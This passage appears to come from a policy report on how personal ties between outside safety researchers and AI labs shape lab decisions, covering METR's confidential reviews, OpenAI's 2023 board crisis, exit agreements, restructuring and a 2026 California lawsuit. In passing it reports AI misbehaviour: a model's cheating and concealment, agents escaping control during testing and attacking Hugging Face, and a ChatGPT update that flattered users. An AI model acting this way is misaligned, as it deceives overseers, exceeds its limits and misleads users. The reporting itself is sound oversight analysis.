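METR says openly that it accepted these terms because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. This affected both the silent exit option and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. This probably helped keep four competitors in the project, but it made the findings less useful to the public, since a regulator or a job applicant would like to know which company was the most careless.

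Trust was probably necessary for this access, though the companies had other reasons to agree. A credible outside assessment could help their reputations, and they risked little by trying because they could leave quietly. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report thought METR was more dependent on the companies than they were on it.

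An exchange with Anthropic gives clearer evidence that a private review can lead to changes. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and in May METR (2026) released two versions of its review of the section on automated research. METR wrote the second version in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text, and expected the company to publish a revised report with similar content. This suggests that Anthropic responded to the review, or at least that the two organizations had agreed on what needed correcting. The changes were to the wording of a risk assessment for models Anthropic already had, and there is no evidence that they altered a decision to train or release a model.

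### Silence in exchange for information

A confidentiality agreement can stop an outsider from speaking publicly about the subject she understands best. Suppose the lab in this report's opening example tells the researcher about the break-out on Monday, on condition that she keeps it secret. She can now give the chief executive better advice, but if he ignores it, she can't take the facts to a journalist or a regulator without breaking her promise. Before the briefing, she could have speculated publicly that a break-out was likely. If she does so now, the lab may suspect a leak, and she may find it hard to show which of her conclusions came from public sources.

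Even without a contract, the hope of another briefing can keep a researcher quiet. This is harder to detect than a redaction because she may not notice it, and no document records what she chose not to write. If a well-known critic has seen a lab's evidence and says nothing, the public may also wrongly assume she found nothing alarming.

METR defends restricted access. It thinks labs should be able to share technical details with outsiders who won't pass them on, and that labs can reasonably check reports for accidental disclosures. It also thinks informal arrangements let both sides try out evaluation methods without the friction of formal oversight. Without a promise of confidentiality, OpenAI might have shared nothing, leaving METR with no incidents to write about. METR published an account of the model's cheating and concealment, and plainly described OpenAI's power over the text.

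Labs see the restrictions differently. Karnofsky points out that an outside reviewer who reaches an unreasonable conclusion can do a lab real damage. The lab chose the reviewer, so the public will tend to believe the criticism, and the lab can't easily rebut it without revealing private details. On this view, labs will open up only to people whose judgement they trust. The public may have reason to doubt those reviewers, however.

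Anthropic tries to deal with this by barring formal outside reviewers from living with, or having a family or romantic relationship with, anyone at the company. A similar rule at OpenAI would have excluded Karnofsky in 2017, when he shared a house with two of its researchers. He says suitable reviewers may be hard to find because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the safety community, and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. The ban doesn't cover the informal feedback that Anthropic says it will usually seek on its risk reports from "trusted external parties".

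Promising confidentiality in return for a private briefing makes most sense when the outsider would otherwise know nothing and can still publish her overall judgement. It makes less sense when the information would soon come out anyway. Shlegeris estimates that a well-connected researcher is only about two and a half months behind an employee. If she agrees to stay silent for a year in return for that lead, she may spend most of the year unable to discuss what everyone else already knows, unless the agreement releases her once the information is public, as METR's did.

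## Did personal trust decide anything in OpenAI's five-day crisis of November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. The crisis is unusually well documented because a lawsuit has since made many of the messages public, and several participants have testified under oath in it.

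Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it in its early years, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The verdict didn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman, because Musk was suing over something else. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 exhibits from the case, describes them as a partial record that supports Musk's claims.

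### Complaints to the directors

The board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They needed a fourth vote to remove Altman.

In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". So friendships on the board had probably protected Altman well before the crisis.

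The independent directors had complaints of their own. According to GeekWire, Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner said she was used to the board knowing little. Altman replied that the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but he accepted that he had probably not emailed them about that release. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley also testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

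Much of the detail came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth.

Toner said in video testimony that one starting point for the firing was Sutskever's decision to confide in her, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The two weren't close, and Sutskever said he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023 and with McCauley no more often than that. He presumably went to them because they had votes and owed Altman nothing, so this is a weaker example of personal trust than it first appears.

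Sutskever's trust in Murati was more personal. After he talked to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

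Sutskever checked very little of what Murati told him. The memo includes her report of what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had said about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. Sutskever didn't ask Lightcap about it. He repeated a claim that Brockman's previous employer had more or less fired him, and didn't ask Brockman either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He named colleagues the directors might want to consult, but didn't know whether anyone had consulted them.

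Sutskever's knowledge of the safety review was also second-hand. In 2023 he thought he knew where Altman stood on sending GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, to the internal safety board. He later told the lawyers that he had only heard about it from others and still didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. The directors were about to fire a chief executive partly because of what one person, Murati, had told Sutskever, who believed her completely and passed it on to them. This doesn't show that Murati was wrong, and she later gave evidence under oath herself.

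### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI with Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the paper praised Anthropic but no longer remembered the criticism. He thought publishing it was a strange thing for a director to do, and close to "obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. By 16 November he and Toner had both signed the document that dismissed Altman.

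Toner was both an outside safety researcher and an OpenAI director, and the two roles conflicted. A researcher who wasn't on the board could have published the same comparison without risking her position, but would have had no vote in November.

According to the testimony, Toner had reasons to want Altman gone besides their quarrel over his wanting her gone. Sutskever had doubted Altman for at least a year, and the board had been unhappy about ChatGPT since 2022. Toner said the cause was a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman disputed this at the trial and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

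### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night, so she had less than 24 hours to prepare.

The next day Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and the board hadn't consulted it. At noon in California the directors told Altman, and OpenAI published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He and Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, resigned from the company by the evening, along with a few other researchers. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and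 Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup".

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to say he had an idea. By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Some time that weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. After the firing, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in blunter words than he could reproduce, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed with her.

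On Sunday morning Scott sent Microsoft colleagues what he called their best understanding of the firing. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces part of his email, in which he wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". At least one of Microsoft's leaders therefore saw the crisis largely as a falling-out between colleagues while they were planning their response.

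That evening Murati and Altman began texting, and they exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes them in detail. D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, but Altman and Nadella had already told him it wouldn't work. Murati, as interim chief executive, had rehired Altman, and she told Altman that D'Angelo knew. The board published a statement standing by its decision, and Murati told Nadella that she wouldn't sign it.

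At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether things looked good or bad. She replied that they were very bad and that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night. They had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, whom she described as "rando twitch guy".

The board needed someone quickly because its first choice had failed. Toner testified that Murati hadn't wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Field doesn't explain how they came to Shear. If a personal recommendation led them to him, that tie had a real but short-lived effect. Shear had a chief executive's formal powers from the start but no history with the staff, who complained in a letter to the board that replacing Murati was against the company's interests. By Tuesday he was talking to the directors about who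 should succeed them.

The employees who signed the letter also threatened to resign, and said they might join the Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. More than 750 signed within days, and Murati's name came first. Sutskever signed on Monday, three days after he had helped to fire Altman. The same day, Murati told Scott that the board was close to resigning.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and three Microsoft executives exchanged texts about who should sit on a new board. They settled on Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director from the old board to stay on. OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night.

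### The call with Anthropic

In Sutskever's account, Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever placed the talks on the Saturday or the Sunday and was sure they didn't happen on the Monday.

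The Anthropic side was excited but described practical challenges. Sutskever was "very unhappy" because he did not want the companies to merge. The other directors seemed to him much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks were very brief. Sutskever believed they ended because Anthropic raised some "practical obstacles", but he didn't know what these were.

Toner publicly disputed this after the transcript came out. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she denied that she had made the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' views. Her denial conflicts with his testimony less than it may seem to, because he never claimed to know who made the first contact. The institute went further than the transcript when it wrote that he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. She and Sutskever do disagree about the other directors'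 views. He was recalling a brief call almost two years later, and each of them has a reputation to protect.

Microsoft may have been one of the obstacles to a deal with Anthropic. According to a 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, including any merger. It had put in 85% of the money that counted towards such votes, so it could effectively veto them. A Microsoft executive testified that the rights still covered changes to OpenAI's structure in 2025. If they also applied to a deal with Anthropic, the directors and the Amodeis could not have completed one without Microsoft's consent, however much they trusted each other.

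Ties between former colleagues may still explain why the two sides were talking within two days of the firing. But the Amodeis ran a competitor that stood to gain control of OpenAI, so they weren't neutral advisers.

The call also gave OpenAI's lawyers a line of attack. During the deposition, one of them asked Sutskever to confirm that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew about the marriage but was vague about Toner's link to the foundation. The lawyer seemed to suggest that Toner favoured a competitor for personal reasons. None of these relationships shows that anyone asked Toner to do anything. But ties that help people arrange a call in a crisis can later make the decision look partisan, and the directors had given the public little other explanation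 for it.

### What Altman's side could offer

Microsoft could offer OpenAI's team jobs. Less than 13 hours after Nadella's first text on Saturday, it had the papers for a new subsidiary ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday night Nadella announced publicly that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key colleagues. He later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

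Trust helped Altman and Nadella work quickly. They could text each other at any hour, and Altman's whole reply to the subsidiary plan was "kk". But Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. He would have had good reason to keep the team together even if he had disliked Altman.

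The Microsoft offer made the staff's threat to leave much more believable. Without the offer, employees who resigned would have risked losing valuable shares and had no obvious place to continue their work together. But some had decided to resign before the offer was made. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had already told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

Brockman, a fellow founder, quit within hours and helped rally the staff. Other AI industry leaders publicly supported Altman. Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. Each gesture was easy to make, but employees could see from them that their colleagues were likely to leave too.

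Toner, one of the directors, later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't make hundreds of people work for him. It might have won some of them over with a convincing account of what Altman had done. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but they didn't give the staff one that changed many minds. An outside safety researcher had even less to offer. She might have praised the directors' courage or advised them on a statement, but she couldn't pay anyone's salary or supply the computing power to train a model.

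### Whose view changed the decisions?

The crisis involved two main decisions, and different people influenced each. The first was to fire Altman, which the directors decided by 16 November. Sutskever and Murati had raised their concerns with the directors before then, and the board acted as Sutskever wanted. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that Sutskever told the court he had spent months gathering evidence. Toner said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. The three independent directors also needed Sutskever's vote, so the board would probably not have fired Altman that November without him.

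Murati and Sutskever were both insiders, though, and Sutskever was a director. Murati's complaints reached the board through private trust, but the directors acted on them by formal vote. An outside researcher without a board seat would have struggled even to learn what was happening, because the directors hid it from most of the company and from their largest investor.

The second decision was to take Altman back. The board could have made it at any time from Friday afternoon until Tuesday, and the firing was public by then. Microsoft clearly had access to the people involved, because Nadella and Altman were in touch throughout and both had dealt with D'Angelo. The outcome also matched what Microsoft wanted. But the board might have given way without Microsoft, because so many employees had threatened to leave. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did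 not want him to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at any kind of thinking. If she was right, the employees' letter alone might not have moved them.

Microsoft's influence on the new board is easier to see. When Altman asked about one candidate, Nadella answered "No". Scott gave another a "strong, strong no". After the court released the names, GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identified her as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, who did not join the board. Microsoft had no board seat and no evident right to choose OpenAI's directors, so this was informal influence by an outsider, backed by a lot of money. That influence had limits. Altman accepted Summers because he wanted to save the company, even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky.

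The Amodeis learned of the crisis in time and OpenAI's directors heard them, but the companies did not merge, so the Amodeis fail the test's third question. Anthropic's own doubts seem to have helped end the merger talks, so the board didn't simply ignore people it trusted.

Neither Sutskever's deposition nor Field's and GeekWire's accounts of the exhibits identify any outside safety researcher without a board seat as an influence on either decision. This is fairly weak evidence that none had influence, because the lawyers were arguing about OpenAI's mission and Altman's honesty and had little reason to ask who else had phoned Toner that weekend. Still, the outcome can be explained without such a call. Toner influenced the firing through her vote, and without her board seat she would probably have learned of it on Friday afternoon like everyone else.

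### Did trust fail, or did the board use too little of it?

One reading of the crisis is that personal trust failed the directors. They relied on Murati and Sutskever, and both signed the letter against them. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and had shown no interest in telling her staff that she had helped bring it about.

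Murati's testimony points to a misunderstanding. She said her concerns were entirely about management and that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also feared that OpenAI would fall apart. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's leadership and apparently shared it with him. This looks more like an attempt to get him to improve than a plan to replace him. She has reasons to present herself this way, but her texts to Altman that weekend fit her account. The directors may have correctly trusted her information but wrongly assumed that she would support what they did with it.

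Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but he seems to have changed sides because he had expected the firing to leave the company intact. He had thought the staff wouldn't feel strongly either way, and he said he wasn't worried about losing his own shares. However, he had a financial interest in OpenAI when he later testified. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* puts his stake at about $7 billion, and he assumed the company was probably paying his legal fees.

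The other reading is that the board relied too little on personal trust because it acted in secret. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. They didn't ask Murati to take over until the night before they fired Altman, and they learned that she would not defend the decision only after it was public. Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to the colleagues he named in his memo. By talking to them, the directors might have tested Murati's claims and learned how many people would leave with Altman.

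The directors had a good reason to keep their plan secret. Within hours of the firing, Altman had the support of most of the people OpenAI depended on, so he might well have stopped it if he had heard about the plan a week earlier. Warning Nadella would have been especially risky, given how quickly he took Altman's side. If the directors had consulted everyone they trusted, they might never have fired Altman.

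But the secrecy argument doesn't apply well to Murati. She already knew about the complaints and had supplied most of the evidence, so the directors would have added little risk by asking her a few days earlier whether she would explain the decision to the staff. If she had refused, they could have looked for another interim chief executive before Friday instead of bringing in Shear in the middle of a revolt. They could also have prepared a fuller explanation for the people they needed to keep.

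More calls to outside safety researchers would probably have helped less. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding and still misjudged the mood of its staff, so an outside researcher probably would not have judged it better. A respected researcher might have persuaded some employees that the directors had acted honestly, but the directors would first have had to show her their evidence, and her opinion alone would then have had to outweigh a job offer from Microsoft.

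The safety community also lost its formal position at OpenAI with Altman's return, since Toner and McCauley both left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company until late 2024, testified that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

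## What have former employees won from outside?

In the two years after the board crisis, OpenAI gave way to outside pressure at least three times. It dropped the harshest terms of its exit agreements within a week, withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update after three days, and over ten months gave up much of a plan to restructure the company. Former employees were essential to changing the exit agreements. They were one group among many in the fight over the restructuring, and they had almost nothing to do with the update's withdrawal.

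### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They weren't allowed to mention that the agreement existed, and if they refused to sign, they risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he thought it would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

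Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal online, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published a second report with leaked company documents, including papers that contained the clause and had Altman's signature. On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees, releasing most of them from the ban on criticism and assuring those who had refused to sign that they would keep their shares.

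Former employees supplied the evidence behind the publicity that forced the change. The agreement required signers to keep it secret, so a journalist could hardly have learned of it except from someone who broke it or, like Kokotajlo, had never signed it. Private objections seem to have achieved little before the publicity.

Altman said his staff had already been rewriting the exit papers for about a month, so people who left later might have got better terms anyway. The rewriting doesn't explain why OpenAI released people who had already signed, or why it did so the day after the second report. Staff morale may have contributed to the decision, because current employees also held shares and would one day leave on the same terms. No regulator had publicly intervened.

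On 4 June, less than two weeks after the release, 13 current and former lab employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". NBC4 Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'* lists their four requests. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public after internal complaints fail.

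The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one in the accompanying press coverage: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Another critic, in CASMI's *The Open Letter*, complained that the signatories had written about their contracts instead of the dangers. The contracts were part of the problem, though, because OpenAI had freed its former staff to criticize the company but not to reveal the confidential facts behind their criticism.

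OpenAI did not commit to any of the four requests in its replies. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's existing anonymous hotline and Safety and Security Committee. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, credited OpenAI for changing its exit terms. But in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

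Some of what the letter's signatories wanted came later. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably helped put the issue before legislators, but it's hard to credit it with more, since a state law has many backers and the signatories had asked the companies to act voluntarily.

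### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's non-profit would keep a stake and run charitable programmes but give up control of the business.

Former employees joined this dispute fairly late. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been urging California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine OpenAI's non-profit status since early 2024, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December, three weeks before the company confirmed its plans. KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reported that the letter cited OpenAI's founding papers, which dedicate its assets irrevocably to charity. Meta and Elon Musk, both competitors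 of OpenAI, were also trying to stop the conversion.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the non-profit's control was central to the company's mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly said so when recruiting staff. Later that month, several former employees signed an open letter asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, to block the plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, helped organise the letter under the name Not For Private Gain. More than 50 California non-profits, foundations and labour groups had sent Bonta a separate petition on 9 April.

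OpenAI announced on 5 May that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It credited civic leaders and its discussions with the two attorneys general. The announcement came about 18 weeks after OpenAI published the original plan and less than two weeks after the former employees' open letter. Negotiations over the details continued until late October.

The attorneys general had by far the most leverage. They oversee charities and could have taken OpenAI to court, and the company was short of time. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had led a $40 billion funding round and could put in less money if OpenAI didn't change its structure by the end of 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition*, 2025). A long court case could therefore have been very expensive for OpenAI even if it won.

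OpenAI also had private access to the officials. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta rebutting a petition against the plan, it referred to matters it had already discussed "in detail" with his office (OpenAI, 2025). Campaigners who rely on public letters may therefore be responding to only part of OpenAI's case.

Bonta agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important concern safety:

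- A committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board.
- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the non-profit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control.

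OpenAI had mentioned this committee in its reply to "Right to Warn". The company could once have abolished it at will, but now has to keep it or face two state governments.

The campaigners won many concessions but did not stop OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The non-profit received 26% of the company, up from a reported 9% to 19% in the earlier proposal. But it lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence if OpenAI builds it, and the two boards still had almost the same members.

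It is uncertain how much of this the former employees won. They spoke before OpenAI committed itself, and the outcome moved closer to what they wanted. But the officials had been investigating for four months before the brief, and they already had the founding papers. The former employees could still add an account of what leaders had told staff about those papers, which might have made it harder for OpenAI to call non-profit control a technicality. The memorandum doesn't help settle the question. In it, Bonta said he was relying "solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI, but lawyers write such clauses to protect a client who might have been misled.

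Jennings's office evidently cared about at least one of the issues the former employees raised. A lawyer there called OpenAI's Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". In the Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain warns that the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI wrote it into its certificate of incorporation.

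### California's lawsuit of November 2026

In May 2026 a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack four months earlier. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance.

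Neither is a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum. That agreement mostly covers who controls OpenAI and who can stop a release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so consumer and nuisance law may have fitted the facts better.

Former staff play a small part in California Attorney General Bonta's case. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Bonta uses the warning to show that the danger is urgent, not to prove what OpenAI did in July. The complaint's most striking figure came from OpenAI itself, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

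Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of these incidents and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The quarterly meetings in the memorandum evidently hadn't given him what he wanted. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that his office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so the office probably still hopes for evidence from insiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

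### An update withdrawn in three days

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the former employees filed their brief, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them even when they described foolish or dangerous plans. Users immediately posted examples online. Altman acknowledged the problem on 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

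OpenAI explained the mistake in a post on 2 May. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests had gone well and users in a trial had liked the update. Public complaints changed the decision within a weekend, after the testers had failed to do so by raising their doubts with the decision-makers before the release.

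The outcry worked so quickly partly because the public didn't need leaks: anyone with a ChatGPT account could reproduce the flattery and post a screenshot. The reversal was also easy, since OpenAI still had the old version and had signed no contract that depended on the new one. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, complained publicly, but so many users did the same that his view can't have made much difference. Neither regulators nor a staff revolt played a visible part. OpenAI watches how users respond to its models, so it might well have withdrawn the update eventually without the outcry, though probably not in three days.

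This is a poor precedent for the problems that worry safety researchers most. Users can't see a model misbehave inside a lab before its release, and they couldn't have reported the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. In such cases, somebody inside the lab has to tell somebody outside, as happened with the exit agreements.

### The price of speaking

A researcher with private access to a lab has a good reason to stay out of public campaigns. If she embarrasses the chief executive, he may not take her call later, when a model has escaped and she is one of the few outsiders who could help. Better terms for departing staff might not seem worth that risk.

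The argument assumes she had the access in the first place. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders, and they probably wouldn't have asked him for advice in a crisis even if he had kept quiet. By speaking, he reached other people. He later led the work on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress that Vice-President JD Vance said he had read. Neel Nanda signed "Right to Warn" under his own name while working at Google DeepMind and kept his job, though the letter was mainly about OpenAI. Beth Barnes had criticised OpenAI openly as an employee, and METR still tested its models later.

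Others have fared worse. Toner nearly lost her board seat for publishing criticism of OpenAI, and the company later sent subpoenas to several of its critics. People who kept their contacts private have also faced consequences.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed.

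OpenAI denies that it fired the three researchers for raising concerns. It says they all broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have a valid case that it can't describe without revealing more secrets, but the researchers can't easily answer an accusation without details.

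The three fired researchers say they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If so, they had informal permission, and it didn't protect them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if normal conduct can become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Some will presumably stop talking to outsiders altogether. That would badly hurt alumni networks, because former employees' knowledge soon goes out of date and they depend on friends who are still inside.

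It is unclear what the three gained by going public. By OpenAI's account, a research leader had told staff in a memo, before the three posted on social media, that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter. These included keeping its promise to admit outside evaluators. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. But Altman had promised evaluators wider access on 12 September, before the firings, and OpenAI had since made a similar commitment in an accord with the White House. The researchers' letter therefore didn't produce the promise, though it may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out.

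Paul Christiano's career fits the case for discretion better. He left OpenAI years ago, worried openly about the risks of AI and stayed on working terms with the labs. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed him to the non-profit's board, though not to the board of the for-profit company. The memorandum with Bonta had required one more director of this kind within a year. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, notes that Christiano arrived about six weeks before the deadline and concludes that the appointment looked like a public relations move during the uproar over OpenAI's safety record. The appointment still gives him a vote. Bonta's legal power created the vacancy, after a campaign in which other former employees had spoken out, and OpenAI chose who would fill it.

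## Do private ties hold when labs and safety groups disagree over laws?

When a safety group sponsors an AI bill, it asks the state to restrict companies where some of its friends work. Such groups have backed two major AI bills in California, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic negotiated over both, while OpenAI opposed them and later demanded private messages from one of its critics.

### The drafting of SB 1047

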